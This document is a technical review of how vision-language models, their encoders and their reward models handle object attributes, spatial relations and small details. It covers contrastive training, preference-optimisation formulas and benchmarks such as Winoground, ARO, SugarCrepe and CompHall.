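# Reward and preference models for vision-language systems: failures on regions, attributes and relations

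## Image-text models, reward models and preference training: the basics

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. VLMs learn first from very large collections of images with accompanying text, then from feedback on their own outputs. Much of this feedback comes from a reward model, which scores outputs. Developers use the scores to train or select another model. Image generators, which produce pictures from text, learn from the same kind of feedback.

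Vision-language models (VLMs) and reward models both capture the overall content of an image better than its details. A caption can name every object correctly but assign a colour to the wrong one, and a reward model may score that caption as highly as an accurate one.

Take a photograph of a red mug, with a small chip in its rim, standing to the left of a blue plate. "A red mug to the left of a blue plate" is a correct caption. "A blue mug to the left of a red plate" is wrong, although it uses exactly the same words. A model can go wrong about this photograph in four ways:

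| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | "a red mug, a spoon and a blue plate" | There is no spoon. |
| Attribute | "a blue mug to the left of a red plate" | Each colour is on the wrong object. |
| Relation | "a blue plate to the left of a red mug" | The plate stands on the right. |
| Missing local detail | "a red mug in perfect condition" | The rim has a chip. |

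The attribute and relation examples only rearrange the ten words of the correct caption, so a program that checked only which words appear would pass both. Getting the colours right requires attribute binding, which means assigning each property to the object that has it. A model can also leave out the chip without writing anything false, as the correct caption above does, so a count of hallucinations (statements that the image contradicts or does not support) would miss the omission.

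It is useful to distinguish these errors because a model can make few of one kind and many of another. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, uses a similar division, with separate types for counting and for parts and wholes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, scores 82 to 87% on a standard test of whether objects are present, but it scored 28.4% on Chodavarapu's spatial questions, where guessing gives 33.3%. A different prompt wording raised the model's spatial score to 41.2%, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but three newer models still reached only 40 to 51%.

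### How a contrastive encoder learns

Most VLMs process images with a network that was first trained as half of a contrastive encoder, a pair of networks that learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The best-known contrastive encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

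Training proceeds in batches of N images and their N captions. One network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each caption. The program rescales every vector to length one, then takes the dot product of each image vector with each caption vector. This gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities form an N-by-N table with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N false pairs elsewhere.

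For each row, the loss measures how well the model matches an image to its caption. A softmax turns the row's similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. The same calculation on each column measures how well the model matches a caption to its image, and the final loss averages the two. Before the softmax, the program multiplies the similarities by a learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a caption with similarity 0.31 gets about 7 times the probability of one with 0.29, so small differences in angle can decide a match.

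CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so it had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 others. Nearly all of the others described something unrelated. For the photograph of the mug, the words "mug" and "plate" are usually enough to identify the right caption, so the model rarely needs to know which of the two is red. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but found it too slow. They deliberately switched to the easier task of predicting which whole text went with which image, which made training far more efficient.

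Later encoders are trained differently. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) train an encoder to judge separately whether each image and caption in a batch match, instead of making captions compete. They also train it to predict a box from the description of a region, and a description from a box. Late in training, they hide half of an image's patches and have the encoder reconstruct their features. They added these tasks partly because plain CLIP-style models are worse at locating things in an image.

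### From encoder to vision-language model

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of square patches and produces a vector for each. A connector, often a very small network, converts those vectors into the format a language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, along with the user's text and generates its answer one token at a time.

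LLaVA set the pattern for many open models. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the original version by joining a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single matrix. They first trained only the matrix on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the instruction examples from human captions and object boxes, so it could not draw on visual details that these left out, such as a chip in a mug.

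Current models keep the three parts but train more of them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a SigLIP 2 encoder, a two-layer connector and a Qwen3 language model. The Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts on roughly a trillion more. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so the language model receives more than the encoder's final output.

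The area each token covers limits how much detail a model can represent. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the figures for two models. LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 by 336 pixels and represents it with a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 starts from 448 by 448 pixels and a 32-by-32 grid, then merges each block of four patches into one, which leaves 256 tokens that each cover a square of 28 by 28 pixels. If the chip is 8 pixels across, it fills at most about 8% of that square, and the token has to represent the rest of the square as well.

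Merging patches saves computation because the language model has fewer tokens to process. A fixed grid uses as many tokens for a patch of blank tablecloth as for one on the rim of the mug. *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neighbouring patches that look alike. Its model used 21.5% fewer tokens than an identically trained grid model and did slightly better on average. However, it scored 4.9 points lower on InfoVQA, a test on infographics, where the answer often depends on tiny print. The grouping sometimes absorbed such details into the larger region around them, and it could do the same to the chip.

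Some developers drop the visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among recent large systems that pass lightly processed image patches directly to the language model. In a controlled comparison, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. A model with no dedicated vision layers did worse on visual understanding, even when parameters were added elsewhere to make up for the missing layers. A VLM could therefore in principle avoid any weaknesses caused by contrastive pretraining, though most still start from a pretrained encoder.

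Chodavarapu points out that the common encoder-connector designs have no component dedicated to matching a colour or a position to the right object. The language model's attention layers, which were developed on text, have to make that match from the visual tokens.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward model for VLMs as one that takes an image, a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. *MSRL* (2026) calls this design discriminative and contrasts it with a generative one, in which a VLM reads both responses and states in text which is better. A judge is a general VLM that scores or compares outputs, with or without special training. Judges may give marks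 out of five, pick the better of two responses or rank a longer list. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were less accurate when a response had only a visual error than when its reasoning was also faulty.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to preferences. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

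P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the correct mug caption a score of 1.2 and the colour-swapped one 0.7. The gap is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that people would choose the correct caption 62 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people made. If they chose the correct caption, this loss is 0.47. Widening the gap to 3 would raise the probability to 0.95 and cut the loss to 0.05.

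The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.7 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.7. A different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. Scores of 1.2 for the mug caption and 0.9 for a caption of another photograph therefore don't show which caption is more accurate.

A reward model's knowledge of colours and positions depends heavily on the pairs in its training set. Li and colleagues built pairs without annotators by changing one fact in an existing caption, such as turning a red fence beside two horses into a blue one. The altered caption is called a hard negative because it is wrong in only one detail. When they instead used captions of unrelated images as the wrong answers, their scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench, a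 benchmark of preference pairs. They attribute the failure to shortcuts based on length and style. Unrelated captions are also easy to reject, so training on them does little to teach a model to tell a red mug from a blue one.

### Training on preferences: PPO, DPO and GRPO

Once developers have a reward model, they train the VLM to produce outputs that score highly. They maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the VLM and a frozen reference copy of it. The KL divergence measures how far the VLM's output probabilities have moved from the copy's. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from.

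*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples outputs from the current model and raises the probability of those that receive a higher reward than expected. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to keep each step small. For language models, the expected reward is usually estimated by a value model, an additional network about the same size as the language model.

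Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the penalised objective: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for r gives the reward as β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the input. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the VLM itself:

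loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the image and prompt, y_w the preferred output, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the correct mug caption 7.4 times as likely (a log-ratio of 2) and the colour-swapped one 20 times less likely (a log-ratio of −3). The difference inside the sigmoid is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same gap as in the reward-model example, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so more strongly for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

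Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes back to sampling and scoring but drops PPO's value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. For each input the model writes a group of outputs, a reward model scores them, and each output gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a VLM writes four captions for the mug photograph, two correct and two with the colours swapped, and the scores are 1.2, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the correct captions get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the reward model did not detect the swap and gave all four captions 1.2, every advantage would be zero and the VLM would learn nothing about colour from this photograph. Scores of 1.21, 1.21, 1.20 and 1.20 would again produce +1 and −1, because dividing by the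 standard deviation magnifies small differences, including noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias and a proposal to remove the division. Removing it, however, weakens the signal from questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

In its basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an output. If the VLM writes "a blue mug to the left of a red plate" when the mug is on the left but isn't blue, the word "left" receives the same penalty as "blue". A holistic reward has this problem because it gives one score to the whole output, without indicating which parts are right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step separately. For captions, the equivalent is feedback on a sentence, a word, a single checkable claim or a region of the image.

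How much such feedback can achieve depends on where the error arose. The encoder may never have represented which object was red. The visual tokens may have encoded the colours, but the language model attached them to the wrong nouns. Or the VLM may have written a correct caption and the judge preferred another. Penalising the words "perfect condition" can teach a VLM to stop praising the mug, but if no visual token encodes the chip in it, feedback cannot recover that detail unless training also updates the encoder.

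## Why CLIP-style encoders mix up attributes and relations

Two benchmarks published in 2022 showed that CLIP confuses attributes and relations. The usual tests of image-text encoders, such as classifying photographs or finding the photograph that matches a caption, had barely revealed the problem.

### Winoground and ARO

For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts wrote 400 examples by hand, each with two photographs and two captions. Both captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits one of the photographs. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A similar example with colors would pair a photograph of a red mug and a blue plate with one of a blue mug and a red plate.

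Let s(C, I) be the model's score for caption C with image I, where C0 belongs to I0 and C1 to I1. Each example earns three scores, all either 0 or 1:

- The text score is 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1), so that the model picks the right caption for each image.
- The image score is 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0), so that it picks the right image for each caption.
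- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

A model that scores at random has a 25% chance of passing the text test and a 25% chance of passing the image test, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. For the group score, both correct pairs must score higher than both wrong pairs. This happens in four of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores, so chance is 16.7%. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) extends the group score to k images and k captions by requiring each correct pair to score higher than every other pair that shares its image or caption.

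Crowd workers did well on Winoground, unlike the models tested. The table gives Thrush and colleagues' results for people, CLIP and VinVL, the model with the best group score at the time. The SigLIP 2 rows come from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025).

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
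| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.3 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.8 | 17.0 | 13.3 |

CLIP can have a group score below chance without systematically scoring wrong pairings higher, because the chance level assumes four unrelated scores and a real model's scores are related. If one photograph scores higher than the other with both captions, the image score is 0. Thrush and colleagues saw this most clearly when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and lighting. Most models then had a group score of 0%.

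Winoground is small, and *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) pointed out that it also calls for common sense and for reading unusual images. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases, large enough to test attributes and relations separately. In the attribute and relation tests, the model sees part of a photograph and chooses between a correct caption and a swapped one, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes and 63% on relations. Averaged over kinds of relation, it scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and in one case gave "the grass is eating the horse"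 a probability of 81%.

In the order tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions, so guessing gives 20%. CLIP chose the original 46% of the time on captions from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, and 59% on those from Flickr30k, a similar set. Some of the shuffled captions were close to gibberish. Larger CLIP models show a similar weakness. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 queries over about a million video frames and found that cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns changed the search results far more than shuffling its words did.

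### How contrastive training rewards a bag of words

A bag-of-words representation records which words occur but not how they fit together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that contrastive training does little to make a model learn more than this. The mug photograph shows how little a model would gain from learning how the words fit together.

A pair of encoders could reach a very low contrastive loss while acting as pure bags of words. The image encoder would register a mug, a plate, something red and something blue, and the text encoder would do the same for the caption. Suppose the photograph's similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the 32,767 unrelated captions in its batch. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, each wrong caption then gets about two billionths of the weight of the right one. Together the wrong captions produce a loss of 0.00007, so also encoding which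 object is red could reduce the loss by at most that amount.

Captions that share only some words with the right one barely change the loss. "A red mug on a shelf" lacks "blue" and "plate", so a bag of words can still rule it out. It cannot rule out a caption with the same words in a different order, such as "a blue mug to the left of a red plate", which would also score 0.30. The right caption's probability would then fall to one half and the loss would jump to 0.69, and the model could lower it again only by learning which colour goes with which object. But a batch drawn from 400 million web pairs will almost never contain such a caption. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) treats the same point formally and concludes that, at web scale, the objective's reward for correct binding and its penalty for incorrect binding both collapse.

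Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the argument on ordinary retrieval, the task that contrastive training resembles. They shuffled the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k and, separately, cut every image into pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost only a little accuracy at matching images with captions. Models can therefore score well on retrieval without using word order or layout, which explains why the standard tests had missed the problem. The result shows that an encoder can do well without learning binding, but not whether CLIP learned some anyway.

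### Training on hard negatives

Swapped captions can be added to a batch that lacks them, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did when they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO to produce NegCLIP. For each caption, a program creates a hard negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For each image, the program also adds one of its three nearest neighbours to the batch, along with that neighbour's captions. A batch of N images then has 2N captions. The image-to-caption loss uses all 2N captions, while the caption-to-image loss leaves out the hard negatives because they have no matching image.

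NegCLIP scored 81% on ARO's relations, up from 63%, and 71% on attributes, up from 62%. On word order, it rose from 46% to 86% with COCO captions and from 59% to 91% with Flickr30k captions. Its image classification performance fell only slightly. Developers have since applied the same training method to generative models.

A year later, *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that some wrong captions in these tests, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the image. It tested two blind models, which receive only the caption. One rates the caption's plausibility and the other its grammar. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, a blind model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. NegCLIP could therefore have raised its scores by learning to reject odd sentences.

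SugarCrepe, built to replace older benchmarks, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, and people removed those that happened to be true. A program then selected a subset in which plausibility and grammar scores favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. NegCLIP, which is trained on swapped captions, beat ordinary fine-tuning on COCO by almost 26 points on the older kind of swap (94.5% against 68.8%), but by only about 5 on SugarCrepe's (76.2% against 70.8%). People scored 99.5% on SugarCrepe's swaps, and all 17 CLIP models trailed them by at least 27 points, although the largest came close to human accuracy when the wrong caption named a different object.

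SugarCrepe questions can also often be answered correctly from the text alone. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model on text alone, fine-tuned it on COCO captions and had it pick the likelier sentence. It averaged 82.3% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for CLIP, and scored 78.8% against 64.0% on swapped attributes. Filtering SugarCrepe with two models had removed only the cues those models could detect.

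The text alone can give away the answer on ARO and SugarCrepe, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a model has learned to bind attributes and relations to the right objects. It also makes CLIP's poor scores on ARO more striking. Udandarao and colleagues recommend group scores like Winoground's, which a model that ignores the image cannot pass because it picks the same caption for both images and gets one of them wrong.

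### Is the binding absent or misaligned?

All these tests compare an image vector with a text vector. A failure could mean that the vectors don't encode which object is red, or that both encode it in ways the comparison doesn't detect. Developers have to retrain or replace the encoder if the information is missing, but a small correction might be enough if the two encodings are only misaligned.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP's image and text vectors separately, using synthetic scenes of two objects whose colours they controlled. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the object's colour from the frozen CLIP vector. On CLEVR, a dataset of coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, compared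 with 12% for guessing among eight colours. When CLIP itself chose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped for the same kind of scene, it was right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Chance is too weak a baseline, so Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise colours without tying them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, which makes CLIP's image result stronger evidence than its text result. In another experiment, they placed one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so that only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in view, while matching the image to captions did no better than chance.

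A simplified example shows how two vectors can both hold the binding and still fail to match on it. Let the first coordinate stand for the shared content (mug, plate, red, blue). Suppose the image encoder records the pairing of colours and objects in the second coordinate and the text encoder records it in the third:

- photograph: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- correct caption: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- swapped caption: (0.8, 0, −0.6)

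The photograph's dot product with either caption is 0.64, so CLIP's scores don't distinguish the correct caption from the swapped one. Multiplying the text vectors by a matrix that moves their third coordinate into the second changes the scores to 1.00 for the correct caption and 0.28 for the swapped one.

Koishigarina and colleagues' remedy, LABCLIP, is a matrix of this kind, which multiplies every text vector before the comparison while both encoders stay frozen. Training starts from the identity matrix, which leaves the vectors unchanged, and uses swapped captions as negatives. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, and from chance to 94% on a set of rendered animals. The matrix has about 0.6 million parameters, whereas fine-tuning all of CLIP involves 428 million. On SugarCrepe's swaps, a LABCLIP trained on COCO scored 74% and NegCLIP 75%, up from CLIP's 62%, though part of those scores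 could have come from the text alone. Text alone is less likely to explain the CLEVR result, because a blue cube with a red sphere is as plausible as a red cube with a blue sphere. LABCLIP did slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, blame the geometry instead. They set out to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can both represent basic content and bind attributes, even with perfect encoders. Applied to the mug and plate, the proof has three steps:

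1. An image of a mug and a plate should be as close as possible to the vectors for "mug" and "plate" and far from everything else. The best such vector is the sum of the two, rescaled to length one.
2. A red mug is still mostly a mug, so its vector is (1 − δ)·mug + p·red, where δ is small. If "red" is equally close to mugs and plates, p is the same for a red plate. For blue there is a similar weight, q.
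3. Adding a red mug to a blue plate gives (1 − δ)(mug + plate) + p·red + q·blue. Adding a blue mug to a red plate gives the same sum, so the two scenes share one vector.

They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation.

The weak point of the proof is its first step. Kang and colleagues initially require only that the image be closer to "mug" than to something absent, such as "spoon", but the proof then assumes the image vector is the closest one possible. A slightly less close vector can include a component that records the pairing, as the three-number vectors above do while still having length one. Kang and colleagues also added random noise to their vectors and found that the two scenes stayed almost identical, but what an encoder learns about pairings need not resemble random noise.

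The two accounts lead to different predictions. If swapped scenes shared a vector, a probe could only guess between the two colours present, and no matrix applied afterwards could help, as Kang and colleagues say of re-projecting CLIP's vectors. If the binding is misaligned, probes should succeed and a matrix should be enough to correct it. For attributes in simple scenes, the 96% from the probes and the 95% from LABCLIP support misalignment.

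For spatial relations the evidence is more mixed. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes, and separately trained a small network to score its image and text vectors. Both stayed at chance, about 25%, on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations. LABCLIP only matched CLIP on spatial reasoning until its training included spatial examples. A single vector also seems to have limited room, since the accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The probe results are compatible with a milder version of the geometric claim, that one vector per image is a poor place to store many pairings and positions, but not with the strict version, that it cannot store them at all.

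Kang and colleagues' remedy avoids relying on a single vector. It keeps CLIP frozen, computes the similarity of every word token with every image patch, and feeds the resulting grid to a small network. A patch's position in the grid shows where it lies in the image. Words such as "left of" get fixed patterns because CLIP's vectors for them carry little visual information. Accuracy on What'sUp rose from 30.5% to 63.7% in the version trained on COCO. Removing the fixed patterns from a version trained on synthetic scenes lowered its accuracy from 62.6% to 48.6%. Recognition got worse in the COCO version, with accuracy on a test of flower species falling from 67.7% to 43.7%. The remedy works only because the frozen patch and token vectors already contain much of what the usual comparison misses, which supports the rival account.

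### Inside the encoders

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for the failure in CLIP's image encoder using Grad-CAM, which traces a score back to the parts of the image that raised it. Given an image of a red square and a green circle, Grad-CAM highlighted the circle for the prompt "a green circle". For "a green square", which matches neither shape, it highlighted both, apparently because each matches part of the prompt. For "a dog behind a pot", it highlighted scattered patches of the dog, the pot and the background.

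They also found single neurons that respond to several features, such as one that fires for circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in the final vectors, but the correlation was weak. Neither the Grad-CAM result nor the neuron result shows that the binding is absent from the image vector. Grad-CAM traces the score from comparing image and text, so its maps would look the same if the image vector contained the pairing but the comparison did not use it. A probe can also read a pairing from many neurons together even if no single neuron represents it.

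Work from 2026 mostly supports the misalignment explanation, with some limits. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) examined small models trained on scenes with two objects side by side. Inside the encoders, the image and text vectors for the same object did not line up, but a rotation fitted on 15 objects brought each pair of vectors much closer together for five other objects. Capacity also mattered. When the captions used both "left" and "right", a model with one-layer encoders found captions that named the right objects but failed to rank both correct descriptions of their positions at the top.

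On the text side, *TIE* (2026) found that CLIP's final token vectors don't clearly show which adjective belongs to which noun. On the usual similarity measures, scores for correct pairs such as "red" and "mug" overlapped heavily with scores for wrong pairs such as "red" and "plate". Attention in the encoder's first layer carried information about the correct pairs. These findings are consistent with the text probes' perfect score, since a trained probe can find a direction that a plain similarity measure doesn't reveal. They also suggest why a cosine comparison has trouble using the information.

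*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* proves an upper limit on recursive binding, where one description nests inside another, for an ideal encoder. It also proves a trade-off between binding and smoothness, which is roughly how gradually the vectors change as the input changes, and measures that trade-off across deployed models.

*BindCLIP* (2026) assumes that each encoder preserves the binding but that comparing their outputs loses it. It keeps CLIP frozen and matches word tokens to image patches, with a constraint that makes tokens compete for patches and patches compete for tokens. This outperformed CLIP's usual single-vector comparison on What'sUp, ARO and SugarCrepe, with the largest gains on relations. Disabling parts of the system at inference showed that its handling of spatial arrangement came from this matching step, so the frozen patches and tokens contained spatial information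 that CLIP's usual score did not use.

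## Why generative vision-language models lose local detail

Generative VLMs misreport small objects, colours and positions even though, unlike CLIP, they do not depend on a single vector per image. This happens for at least three reasons. The image tokens may hold too little detail about a small object. The language model may give the usual answer instead of the one in the picture. Objects that share features may also interfere with one another, so that the model assigns a plate's colour to a mug. More tokens would help with a tiny object, but not when the language model defaults to the usual answer.

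### Small objects and too few tokens

V* is a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution images. In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) ran the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on it. The model scored 79.1% with a limit of about 16,000 visual tokens per image and 61.3% with a limit of 576, the number LLaVA-1.5 uses.

A common remedy is to crop the relevant region from the original image, enlarge it and add it to the input, and some models that caption a chosen region do something similar. The crop can restore detail lost when the image was shrunk, but this accounted for little of the benefit in a test by Wu and colleagues. They compared two crops of the same region, one from the original image and one from the shrunken version the model had already received. The second crop contained no new detail, yet it helped almost as much, falling only 0.5 points short of the first.

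Models can sometimes recover local detail without enlarging the region. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, appending copies of the region's existing tokens to the input raised accuracy by 12.1 points, while copying the same number of tokens from across the whole image raised it by only 2.3. The copies add no new information, but they give the region a larger share of the language model's attention. Some of the detail that seems to be missing is therefore already in the tokens, but the model underuses it.

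Their method, InCue, tries to make better use of it without adding tokens or retraining the model. For each visual token i, it measures A_i, the attention the token receives from the question and answer options, and S_i, how strongly a small change in the token would affect the model's uncertainty about the answer. The product of the two sets a target for the attention:

target_i ∝ A_i × S_i

InCue increases the target within the image window where the target is strongest, then slightly adjusts the visual tokens so that attention moves towards that window. It usually repeats this six times. With the best setting for each benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's V* score at 576 tokens rose from 61.3% to 66.5%. With one fixed setting per model, the average gain across all comparisons was 2.2 points.

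Some answers stayed wrong when the object was extremely small. Attention moved onto the object, but the correct answer barely gained on the strongest wrong one. This happened mainly at low token limits, such as 576. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tokens had already lost the detail. They illustrate the failure with selected examples, so its frequency is unknown.

### Language priors

In other failures, the model attended to the right object but still got its color wrong. It answered that a fire hydrant was red and a tablecloth was white when the pictures showed otherwise. Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to language priors, which are expectations about what is usual, overriding the image.

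Ordinary photographs rarely show when a model is relying on a prior, because the usual answer is usually correct. A model can say that a dog has four legs without using the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) therefore uses pairs of synthetic images that differ only in whether such a count is usual or unusual. Across 16 VLMs, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people remained near the maximum. Most wrong answers were the usual count. Directing the models' attention to the parts they had to count moved their answers towards the correct number, so here too the tokens contained evidence that the models underused. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same kind of error with paired images in five areas, including clothing and medical scans.

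A simpler check is the blind baseline, a model's score on a visual test when the image is missing or blank. A high score means that the model can answer from the text alone, as caption-only models could on older CLIP benchmarks. For a generative VLM, the tester can replace each picture with a plain grey one and ask the same questions.

### CompHall

Chodavarapu built this control into CompHall, a benchmark of 2,860 multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, attributes, counts, and parts and wholes. Each question has a correct answer and two hard negatives. The near negative changes one element of the correct answer, for example by reversing a direction or using another object's colour. The far negative differs more from the correct answer. The table gives an example of each type with LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

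| Question | Correct | Near negative | Far negative | With image | Grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the person relative to the car? | right of | left of | above | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| What colour is the handle? | blue | green | orange | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| How many cars are there? | 11 | 10 | 13 | 38.1% | 24.5% |
| How are the man and the pants related? | the man wears the pants | the pants wear the man | the man wears a game controller | 79.8% | 78.2% |

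The image made a large difference to the colour questions and almost none to the part-whole questions. The part-whole figures come from a separate set of 500 questions, on which six models scored 66 to 95% without the image. With one prompt wording, all six scored higher without the image than with it. Idefics2-8B, for example, scored 95.2% without it and 89.8% with it. General knowledge is enough to reject a near negative such as "pants wearing a person".

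For spatial questions, by contrast, the text reveals little about the answer, but adding the image did not help much either. It raised scores by at most 9 points for the three older models and by 5 to 10 points for three newer ones. A program generated the questions from existing annotations and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

Chodavarapu then fine-tuned three models on 1,996 of the questions, with a loss that penalised a model unless it scored the correct answer above each hard negative by a margin of 0.5. In the first version of the loss, about 97% of the scored positions were placeholders for the image, which don't indicate which answer is correct. The average gap between right and wrong answers was 0.004, so the loss carried almost no information about the answers. Training with this version cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's counting accuracy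 on CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, from 63.1% to 12.6%.

A corrected version scored only the words of the answer. Chodavarapu tested it on CV-Bench's spatial questions, which have two options, and asked each question with the options in both orders because some models favour the first or second option. The table shows the averages, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Before training | All four question types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
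|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Training on all four types raised accuracy by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points, and most of the gain depended on the spatial questions. Accuracy without the image stayed fairly close to chance, which indicates that the models were using the image. In Idefics2, training changed only the language model, so the encoder was already supplying usable spatial information.

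LLaVA-NeXT also generalized beyond the spatial relations in its training questions. Training only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" raised its accuracy on questions about "above" and "below" from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

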